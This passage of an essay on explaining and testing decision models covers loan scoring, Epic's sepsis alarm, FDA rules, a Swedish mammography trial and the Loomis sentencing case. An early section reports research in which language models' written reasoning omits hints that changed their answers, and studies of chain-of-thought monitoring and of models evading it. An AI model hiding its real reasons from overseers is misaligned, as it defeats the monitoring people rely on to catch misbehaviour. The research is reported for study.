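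Still, a lender that claims to need an opaque model should be able to show how much accuracy it would lose without one. The developer can best measure this, because it chooses the model type and can train a readable model on the same data. A deployer can ask for the comparison before buying the model. Where the difference is a percentage point or less, it is hard to see why applicants should accept worse explanations.

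Readable models are a much less viable alternative for images and text. No known model that can hold a conversation is simple enough for a person to read, so developers of generative models need another way to explain them.

### What language models write about their reasoning

A lender that used a language model to assess applications could ask the model why it refused someone. The reply would probably be fluent and sensible, but it would be newly generated text and might have little to do with what produced the refusal.

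Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can omit something that influenced the answer, although it looks like better evidence because the model produces it on the way to the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to test questions and looked for cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, the written reasoning usually didn't mention the hint.

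Those models are now old, and much of the newer research addresses a slightly different question, whether someone who reads the chain of thought can catch a model misbehaving. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that reading it works better than watching the model's actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually more revealing. The most capable models it covers are generally but not perfectly monitorable. That is encouraging for safety, but a rejected loan applicant needs more, because a chain of thought can expose a plan to cheat and still omit the detail that led the lender to refuse her.

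In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their written reasoning reveals, and that additional training after the initial stage made them worse at it. In November, however, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this control can increase with reinforcement learning (training by reward) or training on text that other models wrote. It also found that models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing down any reasoning. Both measures are imperfect proxies, but the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

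Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models get better at this, there is less reason to assume that the reasoning they do write out includes what determined their answers.

Developers may be able to counteract this with extra training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This stage improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less revealing, and also in models that nobody had tampered with. Only someone who can retrain the model, such as its developer, can take this step. Even then, reasoning that helps a reader predict the answer may not fully explain what caused it.

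A lender shouldn't treat a model's chain of thought as proof of why the model made a decision. It can check the chain of thought, like any other explanation, by changing a fact and running the model again. If the written reasoning never mentions an applicant's postcode but the refusals stop when the postcode changes, the reasoning was incomplete. Generative models can give different answers to the same request, so the lender would need to repeat the test many times.

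### Reading the network itself

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a network instead of relying on what it writes or how it responds to altered data. This has long been difficult because individual neurons, the units that make up the network, seemed to do several unrelated jobs at once. In one well-known case, a neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that people would have to separate these concepts before they could understand the network.

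Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found that at least 99% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. The essay presents its argument as a working hypothesis and extends it to language models.

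*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, examined both what activates each neuron in a language model and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to text about a password-cracking program and to text about the Gospels, which seem unrelated. In both cases it adds the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

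According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In one family, the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons per word or word fragment as the smallest.

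Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, an applicant who wants a decision explained can't use a list of thousands of them. Somebody has to condense the list into a few sentences and again choose what to leave out. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so there may often be no short list that covers everything.

This research does offer a better way to check an explanation. A developer that believes certain neurons caused an output can switch them off and see whether the output changes, which is how Shone and Dunlap tested their own hypotheses. This requires access to the inside of the model. A deployer that only sends requests to another company's model doesn't have this access, even where the law makes the deployer responsible for the explanation.

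## The duty to test: a sepsis alarm in hospitals

In a hospital, testing a model can matter more than explaining it. A patient with a dangerous infection needs the alarm to go off in time, and an explanation of why it went off is of little use to them.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as a fever or a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the risk is high enough. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers had adequately tested it.

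The model was proprietary, but it was not opaque, because it was a form of logistic regression and Epic said hospital administrators could see the full formula. Its problems came from how Epic had built and tested it.

### The Michigan study

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They used the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnostic code for sepsis along with two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ failure within six hours of each other.

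The model's c statistic was 0.63, meaning it ranked a patient with sepsis above a patient without it 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The researchers set the alarm to go off at a score of 6. Applied to 1,000 hospital stays, the study's rounded percentages give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
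|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 157 | 773 | 930 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The alarm missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have it. Most of the 23 patients with sepsis it caught received antibiotics in time. In the whole study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one such patient for every 38 flagged stays.

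False alarms do harm too. Anand Habib, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the study, described a patient whose lung disease made him breathless and raised his heart rate. Warnings about him appeared two or three times a day, and each one left the nurses wondering whether they were failing him (MedCity News, *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find*, 2021). Staff who see many such warnings may start to ignore them.

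### Predicting what doctors already suspected

Epic had trained the model to predict which patients the hospital would bill for sepsis. Billing practices differ between hospitals and departments, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognises may never be billed for it. Epic had also defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh said, in summary, that Epic had built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

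The model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics, and the patient's score rises at 2:15. A test that includes every score during the stay will count this as a correct prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

A later Michigan study measured how much this matters. It covered 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, and calculated the c statistic three times for the same model and the same hospital. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the results:

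| Scores counted | c statistic |
|---|---|
| All scores during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only scores before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

A hospital buys a sepsis alarm to find patients whom its doctors do not yet suspect of having sepsis, so the last figure, barely better than chance, is the most relevant. A sales document that gave only the first figure would be accurate but badly misleading. Singh said that Epic's original analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and when it starts. That is fair to Epic, but a hospital reading the model's information sheet could not easily tell that the definition made so much difference.

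The performance of this first version also varied a good deal between hospitals, with c statistics in external validations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* compares nine hospitals and reports that the model did worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the model caught only 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

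### Epic's reply

Epic said the Michigan researchers had left out the analysis and fine-tuning that a hospital must do before it uses the model. It also objected to their threshold, which it said flagged a broad group of patients. It cited researchers in Colorado who had found the model more accurate than their hospitals' existing warning score. In a statement to TechTarget, it described the 183 patients as people staff might otherwise have missed.

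The last point has some force, since 183 patients is a lot for one hospital in less than a year. The objection about the threshold is weaker. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more missed cases, and lowering it does the reverse. Neither changes the c statistic, which depends only on how the model ranks patients, so no threshold would have raised it from 0.63 to 0.76.

Better evidence for Epic came from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, which tested whether the alarm helped patients. Over five months, it assigned about 600 patients to care with or without the alarm, as a clinician involved describes in AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*. Patients in the alarm group received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes, without an increase in harmful treatment, according to Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses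 new research*. The trial was small and took place in an emergency department that had planned carefully who would respond to an alarm, but it shows that a mediocre prediction can be useful if staff act on it well. The Michigan study could not have detected this because it compared scores with records and did not compare patients treated with and without the alarm.

### The second version

Epic started work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that relies on signs of organ failure. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that this definition did not exist when the company developed the first model. Sepsis-3 dates from 2016, two years before Epic released that model.

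The second version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees and is harder to interpret than the formula it replaced. Hospitals can refit it to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems, all of which had refitted it first. Its c statistic ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The range fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right.

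The new model still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. To catch one case that would begin within 12 hours, staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The model also needs a blood count to produce a reliable score in the first hour, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour without a blood count. The study excluded those patients, so its figures leave out cases in which the model could not have produced a reliable score.

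The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, a group of hospitals in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more patients. A developer can't choose the right setting in advance for every customer, so Epic was right that hospitals have work to do before they turn the alarm on.

### How an explanation can replace a review

In the United States, whether a government agency checks such a model before hospitals use it can depend on whether a doctor can follow its reasoning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some software that advises clinicians out of the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

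- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information about the patient or other medical information, such as treatment guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition lets developers avoid premarket review by explaining their software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that FDA issued in January, sets out how to meet this condition. Developers should describe in plain language how they built the model, which data they used and how the model performed in clinical studies, and the software should show the patient information relevant to its recommendation. This applies even if the software is complex or proprietary.

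A developer therefore still needs test results to qualify, but the doctor, rather than the regulator, has to judge them. Few doctors have the time or statistical training to notice that a c statistic of 0.87 was calculated partly from scores recorded after treatment began.

The FDA also expects doctors to be able to see the main variables behind a recommendation. In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram remains a device partly because it doesn't show them. For an opaque model, a developer would probably supply these variables through feature attribution, which can give misleading answers. An FDA official said at a town hall in March, published as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that software using a large language model may also qualify as a non-device if it lets the doctor review the basis for its recommendations well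 enough.

The FDA's guidance lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device, because the alarm is a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. The FDA reasons that people rely more on an automated suggestion in an emergency because they have no time to consider anything else. This seems right, and it would apply even to a model with a readable formula, since a nurse with a deteriorating patient will not stop to check the calculation.

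The boundary is less clear for software that gives a score without an alarm. In 2022 the FDA said that a risk score for a specific disease could not meet the third condition. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against some of these scores. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes this change as an attempt to carve out narrow circumstances. The new policy can cover a score for future heart trouble, but not one for heart trouble in the next 24 hours. At the town hall the official added that not every prediction about the next 24 hours is time-critical, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticizes the agency for never defining "time-critical".

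A developer could try to use this uncertainty to avoid FDA review by arguing that its sepsis score is only for doctors to consider on their morning round. The FDA might well reject that argument. But if it succeeded, a model could escape review because of its intended use, with no evidence that it was any more accurate. The guidance is also not binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

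### What the FDA reviews

In April 2024, the FDA authorised a product called Sepsis ImmunoScore and created a category for software that helps to predict or diagnose sepsis, which it placed in Class II, for devices of moderate risk. A later product can usually reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the developer shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis alarm this way on 30 April 2026, nearly 14 months after the company applied. The clearance covers use alongside other information, not as the sole factor in deciding whether a patient has sepsis (FDA, 2026).

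This requires the developer to produce evidence before any hospital buys the product. But showing equivalence only means comparing the new device with an older one. The developer does not normally have to show that patients do better with the new device than without it, as a drug company generally must for a new drug.

Models also change more often than most devices. A developer ordinarily needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the developer intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. The developer can then make those changes without applying again. Bayesian Health's clearance did not include such a plan.

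The approach would suit a model that hospitals refit to their own patients. The developer could commit in advance to a test that every refitted copy must pass, including a minimum performance on scores the model gave before doctors suspected sepsis. Without such a test, each hospital would use a slightly different model from the one the FDA reviewed.

### A stronger test: mammography in Sweden

A Swedish trial provides much stronger evidence. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray used to screen for breast cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to screening supported by Transpara, an AI system from ScreenPoint Medical. The system gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

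A single radiologist might miss a cancer that a second would have caught, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) chose interval cancers as the main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers decided beforehand that the rate of these cancers could be at most 20% higher with AI than without it.

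| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI passed the test because the top of that range is below 1.20. The range also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a 12% reduction. The increase in cancers found at screening is more certain, and false alarms did not increase.

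The trial avoided the main weaknesses in the evidence for Epic's first model. A missed cancer is usually found eventually, whatever the radiologist suspected, so the outcome did not simply repeat a clinician's earlier judgement. Random assignment made the two groups comparable. The researchers also tested radiologists working with the software, as hospitals would use it. Swedish cancer charities and public bodies funded the trial.

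Such trials are slow, however. The results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined, and they concern version 1.7.0 of the software. Nobody could repeat a trial of this size for every update or every hospital. A sensible compromise would be to require one good trial for each new kind of use, then smaller checks when the model or the patients change.

### Dividing the work

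According to Tech Brew (2021), Epic replied that hospitals must validate, analyze and tune the model before they turn it on. The Michigan researchers also urged hospitals to run their own checks. But a hospital's check is a poor substitute for the developer's, because a hospital may find that a model works badly and be unable to fix it.

Only Epic could have chosen a better definition of sepsis or removed antibiotics from the inputs. Finding these faults once at Epic would also have taken far less work than finding them separately at hundreds of hospitals, and a small hospital may have nobody who can do the analysis. A developer should therefore test its model on patients from hospitals that were not involved in building it, count only predictions that come early enough to help, and publish the results with the definitions used. If the product is a medical device, American law requires the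 developer to show that it is safe and effective, although clearance may require less than this.

The hospital has to do the work that depends on its own patients and staff. It can run the model silently for a few months, choose a threshold, count the false alarms, and decide who will respond to an alert. It should keep checking the model afterwards because patients and treatment habits change. Wong and colleagues recommend local validation even for the improved model, and note that health systems commonly install sepsis models without it. The FDA's device rules for developers do not require a hospital to validate a product it has bought, but a patient harmed by an alarm that nobody had tested might have a negligence claim.

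By Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of its sepsis alarm in August 2025, three years after the second came out. Epic has a duty to tell those hospitals plainly what outside studies found, whether or not a regulator requires it. The hospitals owe it to their patients to switch to the newer version or show that the old one works on their own wards.

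## Whether good test results can replace an explanation

In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that if careful trials show a model works, medicine should accept it even if nobody can explain it. His argument is strong for medicine but much weaker for loans and prison sentences.

### The argument from medicine

London's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

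1. Doctors rightly use treatments that work for unknown reasons. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood.
2. Medical theories are often wrong, so a careful trial is better evidence than a plausible explanation.
3. A less accurate model misses more illness. If a hospital prefers one because people can read it, some patients will suffer for that choice.
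4. Hospitals and regulators should therefore require proof that a model works, but should not require an explanation of every model.

Medical history supports the second premise. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that this theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol, which doctors hoped would protect them. They developed cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group.

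The third premise is less secure, because readable models are sometimes about as accurate as opaque ones, at least on tables of data. Explanations might also help doctors use an opaque model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, which the *Hastings Center Report* published after London's essay, argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and models more accurate together. Researchers could test this in a trial comparing doctors who use the model with and without explanations, and London would presumably accept the result.

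London thinks a model needs more than a high test score. He would limit each model to tasks researchers have validated it for, compare it with ordinary care on outcomes that matter to patients, and keep checking it afterwards.

London discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than average. This matched the records, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But if a hospital had used the score to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care.

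That is true, but somebody has to suspect such a problem before they can test for it. The network would have done well in a test on past records. A trial that sent asthma patients home would have revealed the fault, but some of them would have died. Reading a model can show developers which problems to test for.

London's argument therefore holds only if people can measure the outcome, compare it fairly with what happens without the model, and keep using the model as it was tested. The Swedish mammography trial met these conditions. However, a bank can measure repayment only among the applicants it accepts, and a court cannot reasonably imprison people at random to see which of them would have reoffended. Organisations also use models for new purposes without retesting them, as happened in Wisconsin.

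### Eric Loomis's risk score

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a background report that included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending. He was rated high risk on all three scales: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge cited the risk assessment, among other reasons, when ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

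Loomis appealed. He argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the judge had sentenced him based on how a group behaves, and that the program took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices pointed out that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as how often the police had arrested him, and could argue that the scores were wrong.

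They also restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A score must not determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Judges must also receive a written warning that covers, among other things, the program's secrecy and studies that raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

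COMPAS would have failed London's test, which would have kept its scores out of the sentencing hearing even if somebody could have explained them. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections, which deployed it, had chosen it in 2012, but nobody had completed a validation study on people in Wisconsin. Studies elsewhere had mixed results. One in New York found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study there found it reliable overall, though its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. COMPAS's developer also said he had not designed it for sentencing, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

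Even perfectly accurate risk estimates would have answered only part of Loomis's complaint. Suppose Wisconsin had tested the program and found that, out of every 100 people with his scores, exactly as many reoffended as the program predicted. He could no longer complain that the scores were unreliable. But some of those 100 people would not have reoffended, and the judge could not have known whether Loomis was one of them.

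Even perfect predictions of what people would do could not show how much punishment Loomis deserved for what he had already done. The justices accepted this, and called risk scores a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence. An accurate prediction can also rest on an unacceptable reason. If information about a man's parents improved the forecast, he might spend longer in prison because of his family, and he could object only if he knew that the information had been used.

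Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. He believed that the program counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with other men. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, kept the method secret, so neither side could prove its case. The justices decided that using sex was acceptable because it made the scores more accurate, but they did not establish how the program used it. One of them, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the program, but the court had refused.

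### Reasons that people can use

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them to look after their own interests. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a strong interest in influencing the rules that institutions apply to them, planning around those rules and contesting mistakes.
2. This interest is weightiest where an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it.
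3. People cannot do these things well unless they know the rules and the reasons for them.
4. Institutions can provide this information at a tolerable cost.
5. Institutions of this kind therefore owe people explanations.

A critic of the third premise might say that people need only evidence of unfair treatment, which testing can supply. *The Right to Explanation* responds with the case of Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected for low-skilled jobs after personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants without a lawyer in the family would not know how to interpret such a result.

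The explanation does not have to describe everything that happened inside the model. In Australia, the government sent people demands to repay welfare benefits after an automated system assumed that they had earned their annual income evenly through the year. Seasonal workers who learned of this assumption could show that their supposed debts were wrong without seeing the details of their own calculation. Vredenburgh also proposes giving people free access to experts who can help them understand and challenge a decision.

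The fourth premise is the weakest when a model is opaque. Vredenburgh suggests that developers can build a simpler model that imitates the opaque one and has readable rules, but acknowledges that the simpler model may be inaccurate. On Vredenburgh's account, if a decision can seriously harm someone, or deny them something important they are entitled to, the right forbids an opaque procedure that gives them no chance to understand how to comply. If the decision distributes benefits, a more general explanation may be enough.

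This argument hardly applies to a sepsis alarm, because patients don't plan their lives around its rules or try to comply with them. So a person can consistently agree with London about the alarm and with Vredenburgh about the loan.

### Explanations owed to the public

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that good ends are not normally enough to justify power, meaning the ability to shape other people's lives when those people cannot do the same in return. Those who hold power must also follow proper rules and have the right to exercise it, and the public must be able to tell whether they meet both conditions. If a court or agency cannot explain how it reaches decisions, the public cannot tell.

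Lazar replies that London's argument proves too much, because if good results were all that mattered, nobody would have reason to object to a wise and kindly dictator. Lazar thinks medicine is a special case because researchers can test treatments, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover, whereas a prosecutor and a defendant want different outcomes.

On this view, the explanation is owed mainly to the political community, including people the model never scores. It can therefore describe the whole system, including its rules, the data behind it and who is responsible for it. Where publication would do harm, the public's representatives can examine the system in confidence. Wisconsin, for example, could have had independent experts inspect the COMPAS formula and report to the court without publishing it. Loomis would have learned how the program used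 his sex, and Northpointe would have kept most of the formula secret.

The argument is weaker for private companies. Lazar thinks it still applies with much the same force when a company governs on the public's behalf, for example when an online platform enforces copyright law, but accepts that the full procedural standards may not apply to ordinary market power. An Austrian phone operator refused CK a contract, so Vredenburgh's argument would help CK more than Lazar's would.

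### Whether people explain themselves any better

After Loomis challenged his sentence, the trial judge said it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. The judge may not have known whether this was true, and nobody can check it, because the judge would have to sentence Loomis again with no memory of the scores.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque models overestimate how well people can explain their own decisions. People often mistake their real motives and invent reasons afterwards. The researchers quote an expert who says that human credit checkers rely heavily on the first few seconds and on how much they like the applicant. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in order to reject it:

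1. Opaque models are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that such models should be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to worry about this.

Zerilli and colleagues are more moderate than this summary suggests. They support some kind of right to an explanation and mainly object to demands for details of a model's internal workings. They would prefer explanations like the ones people give each other, which refer to beliefs and aims.

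The first premise is partly right, because a lender can rerun a model with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a judge. But courts keep a record of the evidence, allow appeals and require judges to give reasons. Lazar points out that these procedures let people explain a decision without knowing the judge's private motives. A model can fit into such procedures too, but only if its developer and deployer disclose enough about it.

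The second premise has more serious problems. If loan officers decide in the first few seconds, applicants have good reason to demand more from them as well. The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. For example, when a machine malfunctions because of a technical detail, people need an explanation of its design to understand what went wrong.

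If a driver brakes hard for a plastic bag and says she thought it was a child, that is usually all anyone needs to know. If a self-driving car makes the same mistake, engineers also need to know what else could trigger it, because every car with that software may have the same fault. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing the point, that people, unlike models, have a right to privacy that protects them from some kinds of scrutiny.

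Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think that people wrongly believe they understand how others make decisions, as Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society. This overconfidence may also be why people demand less explanation from each other than from models, but it does not settle whether models should meet the higher standard.

### Explaining the decision or the model

The philosopher Scott Robbins objects that the duty to explain depends on the decision, not on the model behind it. This fits COMPAS well, since a prison service that uses a score to offer someone drug treatment has much less to explain than a judge who uses the same score to send him to prison. The Wisconsin Supreme Court drew a similar distinction when it let judges use scores to help set the terms of supervision but not the length of a sentence.

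If Robbins is right, a law that required every model to be explainable would be misdirected. The duty to explain would fall first on the deployer, which makes the decision. But the deployer's stated reasons may leave out a score that decided the outcome. Wisconsin's rule makes this omission easy, because a judge who has seen a high score can cite the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record instead. If the score influenced the result, a faithful explanation has to include it, and the deployer will need the developer's help to explain the score.

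Robbins also argues that requiring explainable models would make machine learning unnecessary. To approve an explanation, people must know which considerations should count, and if they know that, they could write the rules themselves. But knowing which considerations should count doesn't seem to be enough to write the rules. A bank may know that income and missed payments are acceptable grounds for refusing a loan without knowing how much weight to give each one. It can use machine learning to find the weights and still end up with a formula that people can read.

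### What the developer owes

Developers rarely make the final decision about anyone, but they do expose people to risk. Loomis did not choose COMPAS, just as hospital patients do not choose their alarms. Everyone imposes some risks on strangers. Drivers, for example, can justify this partly because they accept similar risks from each other and benefit from the same roads. Patients also stand to benefit from an alarm that sometimes fails. Loomis bore the risk of a wrong score mainly for other people's benefit, so those who exposed him to it needed a better justification.

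The developer also makes money from the model, which makes it fair to expect the developer to pay for proper testing. The duty of care would exist without the profit, since a free model can do as much harm. The developer also knows most about the model, including what data went into it and which tests it failed or was never given. A deployer or a court can seldom learn these things unless the developer discloses them.

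If Northpointe did not know how the courts were using its product, it could fairly reply that they misused it. But a developer that learns that judges are using its model for a purpose it never tested should tell them clearly that it is untested and, if it can, stop supplying the model for that purpose. Lazar observes that Northpointe's chief executive could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness. No single trial judge has that much influence, so it would be odd if only the judges had to account for their choices.

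Some professional codes already cover part of this. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large computing professional body, adopted its current code of ethics in 2018. Under Principle 2.5, members should evaluate systems thoroughly and take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently while it is in use, or not deploy it. The code is not law, and it addresses individual professionals, who may have little say over what their employer sells. Because Principle 2.5 is about evaluation, a developer could also follow it carefully and still leave Loomis without an explanation.

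Philosophers commonly hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Developers of opaque models can therefore argue that if nobody can faithfully explain what a large neural network does, they have no duty to explain it. Draft guidance from the engineers' organisation IEEE, quoted by Zerilli and colleagues, similarly required that overseers have access to a system's logic "if possible", and that there be other ways to uphold transparency if not.

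Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead. This works when people can measure the outcomes fairly, but for a criminal sentence or a refused loan, it has the same problems as London's argument.

The argument that developers have no duty to give explanations they cannot produce also leaves out their earlier choice to supply the model. A man who cannot swim has no duty to dive in after a drowning child, but he should not have taken a job as a lifeguard. Similarly, a developer that cannot explain its model can still decline to supply it for decisions that require an explanation, and a deployer can decline to use it for them. Their duty is therefore to provide the explanation or keep the model out of those decisions.

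Not using an opaque model also has drawbacks, which vary greatly between uses. For sentencing, they may be small. A study that Justice Abrahamson cited found that a model with only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests) did as well as COMPAS. A defendant could see those facts and argue about whether a judge should use them. For finding cancer in X-ray images, there may be no readable model that works nearly as well as an opaque one. If so, a developer that withheld a well-tested opaque model would leave some women with cancers that the model could have found.

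## Colorado's change from a duty of care to a duty to explain

In May 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care that these systems did not discriminate. The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the duty of care and mostly requires companies to give people information. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

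### What the 2024 Act required

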